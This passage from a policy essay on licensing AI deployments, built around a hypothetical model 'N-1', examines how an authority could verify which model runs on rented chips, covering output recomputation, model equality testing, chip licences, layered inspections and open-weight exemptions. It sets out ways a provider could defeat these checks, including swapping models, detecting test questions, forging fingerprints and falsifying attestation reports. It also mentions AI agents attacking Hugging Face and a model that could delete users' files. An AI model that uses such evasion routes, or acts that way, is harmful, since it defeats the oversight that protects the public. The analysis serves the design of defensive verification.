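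4. Fenwick averages the gaps between the totals and compares the result with the range that honest machines produce.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. They ran each model in nine set-ups, using 2,000 questions and collecting about a million tokens of answers per set-up. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, while others contained a deliberate change.

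| Change | Tokens needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|
| Compressing the weights to 4 bits | 100–500 for the two smaller models |
| Using the wrong seed | 100–500 for the two smaller models |
| Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 for the two smaller models |
| Slightly increasing the randomness | A few thousand on matching equipment; not reliable for the largest model on mixed chips |

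These results are for false-alarm rates of no more than 1%. They are impressive because a compressed copy behaves much like the original, and a completely different model should be easier to catch. But the experiments did not test fine-tuning, the change that would worry a licensing authority most. A version of N-1 fine-tuned to remove its refusals might answer questions about cooking almost as the original does and differ only when someone asks for help with a weapon.

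If Northlake used an unlicensed model for one answer in 1,000, Fenwick would need to check about 3,000 random answers for a 95% chance of including at least one from that model. At 500 tokens each, that is 1.5 million tokens, which N-1 can process on one chip in about an hour and a half, at a cost of about $3. But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check would also flag about 30 answers from the licensed model. Before accusing anyone, Fenwick should recompute the flagged answers on the same type of chip that Northlake used.

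Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Fenwick needs N-1's weights and real customers' conversations, which neither Northlake nor its customers will want to hand over. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and secure the chips, while the developer would control everything that left the cluster, so little more than the verdict could get out.

Northlake could also give Fenwick false records, by sending customers answers from another model while recording what N-1 would have written. Fenwick could catch this by opening ordinary customer accounts, asking questions and checking that the answers it gets appear in the records.

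Several newer methods try to reduce the work or the exposure. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, check a small fraction of requests cryptographically and report a loss of less than 1% in output. They designed the system to catch companies that switch to a cheaper model or overcharge. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider stores intermediate results from each block of the model's layers, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside protected hardware, so the whole model doesn't have to fit in the protected memory. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* tested its sampled checks against two natural ways of forging a record, and neither succeeded.

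The numbers a model computes internally can reveal a change much sooner than its text does. Karvonen and colleagues tested a second method, in which the provider saves a short fingerprint of those numbers, and detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out, a matching fingerprint does not show that the model wrote the text. Northlake could have another model write an answer, run the answer through N-1 and save a fingerprint that matches.

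The software for Token-DiFR is public and works with a widely used program for running models. Anyone can already use it to spot-check companies that host open-weight models. For N-1, the authority would first have to get access to the weights and the seeds, and the method would need testing on a much larger model.

### Comparing answers from the outside

Without the weights or the seed, Fenwick can still ask N-1's public service the same questions many times and test whether the answers follow the same pattern as the licensed model's. One such method, model equality testing, used an average of ten answers per question. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives its median power as 77.4%, meaning it had about a 77% chance of detecting a typical change. Running three independent tests would raise that chance to nearly 99% but also cause more false alarms.

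Outsiders cannot check whether a closed model is the licensed one, because they have no licensed copy to compare it with. They can only check whether the service has changed since they last tested it. Fenwick can do more because it had N-1 during certification. It could save thousands of N-1's answers to secret questions and later compare them with the public service's answers. It would have to collect the saved answers using the same filters and system prompt as the public service, or a difference caused by those settings would look like a different model. It would also have to retire each question after use, because Northlake sees every question sent to its service.

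*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes three levels of cheating. The simplest provider swaps the model without checking who is asking. A more careful one recognises known test questions and sends them to the genuine model. The most determined tries to imitate the genuine model's pattern of answers. Volkswagen cheated in the second way when its diesel cars detected an emissions test and reduced their pollution until it was over.

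Tests are harder to recognise when they use new questions and come from ordinary-looking accounts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on output often work poorly against realistic substitution. It proposes a trusted auditor that holds secret test material but sees only what users see. Neither precaution would help if Northlake gave the unlicensed model only to one favoured customer, because Fenwick's accounts would always get the real N-1.

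These tests cost little to run, are ready to use, and don't require Northlake's cooperation. They are most useful as a first check. If the public service's answers start to differ from N-1's, Fenwick can ask for the records and recompute a sample.

### Chips that need a fresh licence

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a licence of its own. The licence is a signed digital file that lets one chip do a set amount of computing. A meter in the chip counts how much it has done. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator loads a new licence.

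The meter could measure arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy use, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). Clock cycles are relatively easy to count and hard to falsify. Each licence names a particular chip, so the operator cannot copy it to another. Each licence also has a higher serial number than the last, so nobody can use it twice. The chip checks the licence's signature against a public key that the chip's owner cannot change.

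A chip serving N-1 performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a 30-day allowance would be about 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations. If the authority revoked N-1's licence, it could stop issuing allowances for those chips. The chips would then all stop within 30 days, even if Northlake and Harbor Cloud refused to cooperate.

But the meter works like a prepaid electricity meter, which counts units regardless of which appliance uses them. With the same 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations, the chip could produce about 780 million tokens with N-1 or 13 billion with Northlake's small distilled model, or it could run a weather forecast. If the authority approved an allowance for N-1, the meter would not stop Northlake from using it on a model that had failed every test.

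To tie the allowance to N-1, the authority would have to combine the two technologies. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation. An inspector issues this confirmation only after checking the chips' signed records of what they ran. The combination would be powerful, but it would have every weakness of attestation.

Whoever issues the allowances can switch off a large part of the economy's computing, by malice or by mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. In a milder version, the chips' owner would issue the allowances while the inspectors watched, so the inspectors would know about every chip in use but could not stop one. For a domestic licence, the milder version seems better, since a court can already order Harbor Cloud to disconnect a machine.

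Parts of the technology exist. Secure boot is common, and Intel sells licences that unlock features of its processors. But O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licences for AI chips as at an early stage. Open questions include how to protect the meter from tampering and how to handle licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. If the scheme requires major changes to chip designs, it could take several years to reach production, while manufacturers keep selling chips without it.

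### Six layers of verification

Someone can defeat any one of these checks, so the authority needs several that fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues studied how to combine checks for agreements between governments that do not trust each other, and identified six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it could apply to N-1 | Main weakness | What remains to be done |
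|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of the models they run | People can hack the chips | Limited versions exist; strong ones may need new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices read some of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The best taps need redesigned equipment | Design, manufacture and testing |
| Power and other physical sensors | Inspectors recompute samples and check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Large margins of error | Research on several unsolved problems, then installation |
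| Whistleblower programmes | Engineers report a swapped model | Those involved may be few and loyal | Little |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for stories that do not fit together | Staff may lie well | Little |
| Intelligence work | Agencies look for evidence without the developer's help | Others cannot easily check the findings | Governments already do it |

A domestic authority could send inspectors with search powers, so it would rarely need spies. The other five layers could all apply to N-1, and if one fails, the others can make up for it.

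Suppose Northlake falsifies the chips' reports to show all 3,900 chips running N-1, when 800 of them are running an unlicensed model. The signed reports look valid. Recomputing N-1's recorded answers finds nothing wrong either, because those answers did come from N-1. But the 3,100 chips still running N-1 can produce only about 8 × 10¹⁰ tokens a day, when all 3,900 should produce 10¹¹. Northlake could blame low demand, but power meters would show that the 800 chips were busy. The engineers who falsified the reports would also know about it, and any of them could tell the authority.

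If Northlake had a 50% chance of getting past each of three independent checks, it would have only a 12.5% chance of getting past all three. Two checks that rely on the same chip maker's key would not be independent, because they could fail together.

Every part of the problem also needs at least one good check. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- confirming that the declared work really happened as declared;
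- confirming that the declared work followed the rules;
- ruling out undeclared work in known data centres;
- ruling out hidden data centres.

A cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 99% of violations in the first three tasks but only 20% in the last, Northlake's chance of getting caught is about 20%.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large violation could be hard to keep secret. This protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people need to know. Before buying any equipment, the authority should set up a confidential reporting line and protect staff who use it from dismissal.

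External sensors would take longer. Companies can add them to existing chips, but precise measurements might need one per chip, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would miss more. Secure features inside the chips would probably take longest, because fixing a serious flaw might have to wait for the next generation of hardware.

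The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated checks inside chips to take a few years to develop and install widely enough, but the experts it cites disagree widely. The most optimistic think that hardware good enough for use between governments could be in large-scale production in two years, for tens of millions of dollars. The most pessimistic call it a "total impossibility". The hardware doesn't have to be as good for a domestic licence, because the authority can inspect Harbor Cloud's buildings and prosecute Northlake's managers.

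When the checks disagree, the authority will often not know whether the cause is a fault or fraud. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous evidence gradually, starting with a request for clarification and moving up to an investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause. For N-1, Harbor Cloud would first restart the machine and repeat the attestation. If the mismatch remained, Fenwick would recompute a larger sample and the authority would send an inspector. Harbor Cloud would disconnect N-1 at once only if there were signs of immediate danger, such as attacks on other people's computers.

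## Where the compute check does not reach

All these checks work best when N-1 runs on thousands of chips owned by an independent company in the country that issued the licence. In late 2026, much of the industry is not set up this way.

### Developers that supply their own computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. An authority could therefore reach most of the world's AI chips through five companies. But Google and Meta also develop frontier models, and their laboratories presumably run mostly on the parent company's chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips. The table lists their main suppliers, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

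| Developer | Main sources of computing power | Ties between them |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Same company |
| Meta | Its own data centres, plus some rented capacity | Same company |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Microsoft is a large shareholder |
| Anthropic | Google and Amazon | Google owns 13.4% and Amazon 14.6% |

OpenAI and Anthropic also want data centres under their own control. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than ten letters of intent for over a gigawatt of capacity and hoped to secure at least ten gigawatts within a few years, according to a report in The Information relayed by 董 in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*. Under this kind of lease the developer usually buys and runs the servers itself, so it becomes its own compute provider. Two months later OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher,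 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A landlord that supplies only buildings and electricity could cut the power but would not know which model was running. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, N-1's 3,900 chips would draw about 5.5 megawatts, roughly 0.05% of such a campus's capacity.

Anthropic will still rent most of its computing for the foreseeable future, and some of its new suppliers are small or very young. In August it signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a provider that had launched about a week before (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts from TensorWave (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Both laboratories have also looked for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Uko (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for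 smaller data centers*). Even a 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 H100s, more than three times what N-1 needs. New providers make the market less concentrated, but a licensing law would have to give them time to hire compliance staff and learn the procedure.

### Providers that own shares in their customers

Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The shares carry no vote, but both companies lose money if the price falls. A 1% drop would cost Amazon $1.6 billion on paper, whereas refusing to serve N-1 would cost Harbor Cloud $68 million a year in rent.

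Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $121 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Either provider might therefore still receive these payments if it refused to run one model, which would give it one less reason to ignore a missing licence. But cloud companies also keep a fee when they resell Anthropic's models, so a refusal could still lose them money. Such sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

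A provider may also be too eager to refuse. Amazon and Google sell models that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic's prospectus calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Anthropic also rents compute from a direct rival, xAI, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month (Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*). The export controls of June 2026 began with a weakness in Fable 5 that Amazon found and raised despite its large stake in Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon was worried about security, wanted to hurt a competitor, or both.

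Northlake could not easily avoid the problem by choosing a neutral supplier. Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD bought Anthropic shares at the listing too, and Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing OpenAI's payments on the ten-gigawatt campus. Nvidia also makes the keys that sign its chips' attestation reports. A hardware check on Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore depend on a company with a financial stake in the result.

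The cheapest remedy is a separate compliance unit inside the provider. Its head would report to the board and earn no bonus linked to sales or the share price, and the board could dismiss them only if it gave the authority a written reason. This should be enough for a provider with a minority stake in the developer, because the developer is still a separate company whose records an auditor can compare with the provider's. It is too weak where the provider and the developer are one company, because the unit would be policing its own employer, as Boeing's staff did when they helped to certify the 737 MAX.

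Outside inspectors would be more independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. An AI authority could place four at each of ten companies for about $14 million a year, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. That is almost as much as CAISI's 2026 budget. The inspectors could compare power readings with the work the company declared, look through its job schedules and talk to its engineers. They would need to rotate between companies every few years so that they did not become too friendly with the people they inspect.

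The authority could also make the check itself. Machines would send their signed attestation reports straight to the authority, so nobody at the company would decide whether N-1's report matched its licence. But officials should not also control the network connection. If the authority has to order the company to disconnect a model, the order leaves a record that a court can review. An official who controlled the connection could secretly shut down a rival of a favoured company.

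Developers that supply their own compute should have both the inspectors and the direct reports, but neither would help with a data centre they had not declared. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification. Images would show a new gigawatt campus but would be unlikely to reveal 5.5 megawatts of chips in an ordinary industrial building, so the authority would have to rely on records of chip sales and on staff who disclose the site.

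### One copy on one server

If Northlake stores each of N-1's weights in one byte instead of two, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At the earlier estimate of 300 tokens a second per chip, the server would produce 2,400 tokens a second, enough for about 20,000 ordinary users. Renting the server at $2 per chip-hour would cost $140,000 a year, and buying the chips would cost about $240,000.

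A single server can also do a lot of damage if misused. If an AI agent produces 50 tokens a second, the server could run 48 agents continuously. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would have needed about 117 of the server's chips if they had all worked at once. Harbor Cloud would start asking for licences at 100 chips, so a somewhat smaller attack could stay below the threshold.

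Lowering the threshold to eight chips would apply the check to many harmless customers. Nvidia shipped enough H100s in 2024 alone to fill about 190,000 to 250,000 eight-chip servers. At $6,000 per customer, the check would cost about 4% of the rent on one server, compared with 0.3% of the rent on 100 chips. The check would also miss anyone who owned their server instead of renting it.

For a closed model, better protection of the weights would help more, because an outsider needs a stolen copy to run N-1. The authority could require Northlake to keep a list of every complete copy of the weights, limit how many people can access them, and report a suspected theft within hours. After a theft, the authority would have to rely on the police and intelligence agencies to find the copy, and on the makers of vulnerable software to fix it before anyone uses the model to attack it.

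People who run a model on this scale usually have to use a weaker one. In September 2026, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the best model of any kind on a widely used index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Even at half a byte each, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 of the 80-gigabyte chips, which is still well under 100. Moonshot AI publishes the weights, so people can get them without stealing them.

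### How far open-weight models lag behind

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each model's score on an index of general ability. Earlier open models had similar lags at release, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between laboratories could be wider.

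The lag is longer for some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmarks are public. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared scores on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train towards questions they have seen.

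These lags limit what a licence for N-1 can achieve. In the invented timetable, Northlake gets its first licence for N-1 on 28 August 2028. If the general lag stayed at 93 days, anyone could download a comparable model by the end of November. A model with N-1's hacking skills might follow around March. The authority might still be deciding then whether to let Northlake expand from a few dozen customers to a few thousand.

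Even a model some months behind the frontier can be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The browser's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. If all $1,000 went on rented chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay for an eight-chip server for about two and a half days, and no provider would notice a job of that size.

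### The case for open weights

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, argues that open models let people build what no company would sell them. A broadcaster in New Zealand develops speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under terms that keep the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. "None of them asked permission", says Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. Under a licensing law, a volunteer group might have nobody to sign an application and no money for the tests.

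Open models also cost less. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Krikorian said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Competition from these models limits what the largest developers can charge. A company that runs a model on its own machines also doesn't have to send its customers' data to anyone else.

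Nobody can take an open model away, which critics consider dangerous but users value. When Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in June 2026, customers lost access within hours because of a letter that was not addressed to them. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. People outside the United States have even more reason to value having their own copy, since the letter was aimed at foreigners.

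Safety research also depends on open weights. Schnabl and colleagues built their protected audits around Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick. Researchers elsewhere can repeat those experiments only because Meta published the weights. Without open models, far fewer people could study how models misbehave or invent ways for an authority to check on them.

Supporters of open weights argue that restrictions would mainly hurt the country that imposed them. In August 2026, seven of the top ten models by amount of text handled on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight models built in China. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, developers everywhere would build on Chinese ones. According to Krikorian, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

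Much of this is persuasive, but a good part of it concerns models that no sensible threshold would cover, such as a cassava model on a phone, which could not help anyone break into a bank. The argument from research is also weaker than it sounds for the most capable models, because their developers seldom publish much more than the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose training data and code are also public. By Mozilla's count, none of 16 notable releases included all the information about the data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difficult cases are the few open models each year that can do something dangerous that no earlier open model could.

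### Approval, upload checks and exemptions

For those few models, the law could require approval before publication. The authority would assess what someone could do with N-1's weights that they could not already do with the best model on the internet. It would refuse approval if, for example, the weights would let someone break into well-defended networks. The refusal should expire after, say, six months, because by then another open model might have the same ability, in which case keeping N-1's weights private would no longer protect anyone.

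Approval would bind Northlake but not Moonshot AI. Model-hosting sites could help a little with foreign releases. Hugging Face, for example, could ask for a licence number when someone uploads a file of more than 50 gigabytes, and block any file whose hash matches a refused model. The size threshold would cover N-1 even if someone compressed it to 4 bits per weight. These checks would miss Northlake's small distilled model, which is 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and an altered, unlicensed copy on a site in another country. The leak of LLaMA in 2023 showed how quickly users spread a file by other means. The main benefit would be early warning, since the site could tell the authority about a very large upload before making it public.

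The unpublished White House framework takes a third approach and reportedly exempts all open-weight models. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the administration as trying to limit security risks without losing the technology race to China. An exemption is easy to administer and avoids the constitutional dispute over publishing weights, but nobody in government has to test an open model before release, however capable it is. A better rule would exempt only open models that are no more dangerous than those already available and require tests for the rest.

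None of these rules can recall weights that are already public. But most people who use an open model do not run it themselves. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named the cost of computing, the most common complaint about open models. Many rely on companies such as Fireworks that run the models in data centres and sell access. A compute provider could check these services just as it would check N-1's. Heim and colleagues say the same methods could help to regulate companies that offer ready-made models, but their definition of a compute provider excludes these companies, so a law would have to mention them expressly.

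Someone must also apply for an open model's licence. Moonshot AI has no reason to seek an American licence for a model it gives away, and each host would prefer that a competitor paid for the tests. The authority could test the few most capable open models itself as soon as they were released, and publish one decision that applied to every host. If it found a model too dangerous, the large hosts would have to stop serving it, but anyone with a few servers and a copy of the weights could still run it.

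### Providers in other countries

If the United States were the only country to require a deployment licence, Northlake could save months by launching N-1 from a data centre abroad. The host country would gain the investment and $68 million a year in rent, and its government might see little reason to copy the American rule. Heim and colleagues write that this is why their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

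For now, the threat to move is less serious than it sounds. The five largest owners of AI computing power are all American, and they held about 70% of the world total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5%, and everyone else, including other American firms such as CoreWeave, held about a quarter. A US law could cover American providers' data centres abroad as well as foreign providers' data centres in the United States. For example, the London company Nscale will supply Anthropic from a campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*).

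But N-1 needs only 3,900 chips, and a medium-sized provider in almost any rich country could supply them. So the law should also forbid Northlake from offering N-1 to people in the United States without a licence, wherever the chips are. This ban works against a company with American offices and bank accounts. A foreign developer with neither could ignore it unless the United States blocked its website.

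Mutual recognition would remove much of the reason to move. If Britain and the United States both licensed models and accepted each other's decisions, Northlake would apply only once, and providers in both countries would install both authorities' public keys and download both status lists. If either authority suspended N-1, the other would hear within the hour and could suspend it too.

Aircraft regulators have long accepted one another's work. European officials relied on much of the FAA's assessment of the 737 MAX, but after the two crashes they did their own review before letting it fly again. An agreement to accept other countries' AI licences should keep the same right of review. Otherwise developers would apply wherever the tests were easiest, and every other country would have to accept the result.

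Countries could start by recognising each other's evaluation certificates, since they can't recognise each other's licences until more than one country issues them. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, so shared tests are practical. Each government would then make its own decision on the same evidence, so governments could differ on how much risk to accept. An American board would have no use for China's pass marks for political content, but the two countries might one day recognise each other's tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

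The United States could also use its influence over chips, since it already controls exports of the most advanced ones to more than a dozen countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that good checks on how buyers use their chips could replace some outright bans. For example, a buyer in the Gulf might receive 50,000 chips on condition that it looked up licences, kept records and admitted inspectors. The American seller would earn more than under a ban, and the buyer would get chips it otherwise couldn't.

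Such conditions are easiest to enforce while the buyer still wants more chips. After the last delivery, the United States could do little about a broken promise unless the chips stopped working without renewed permission. Buyers might also turn to Chinese chips, or resent American officials in their data centres. Export conditions therefore seem more useful for bringing countries without a licensing law into the system than for pressuring allies, who can negotiate mutual recognition instead.

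### Harms that the check can still reduce

A check on large commercial deployments is most useful against harm that grows with the number of users. If N-1 sometimes deleted customers' files or encouraged people to hurt themselves, a service with ten million users would cause about 500 times as much damage as one with 20,000. The check also helps against the many would-be criminals who have neither the skill nor the money to run a large model themselves, because they depend on a public service whose filters the authority can test.

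The check would also make it harder for a company to run thousands of agents on an unlicensed model, because that many agents need enough chips for a provider to notice. It would matter most in the first months after a new ability appears, when only a few closed models have it. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, the authority could stop most of its use within hours by contacting a handful of providers.
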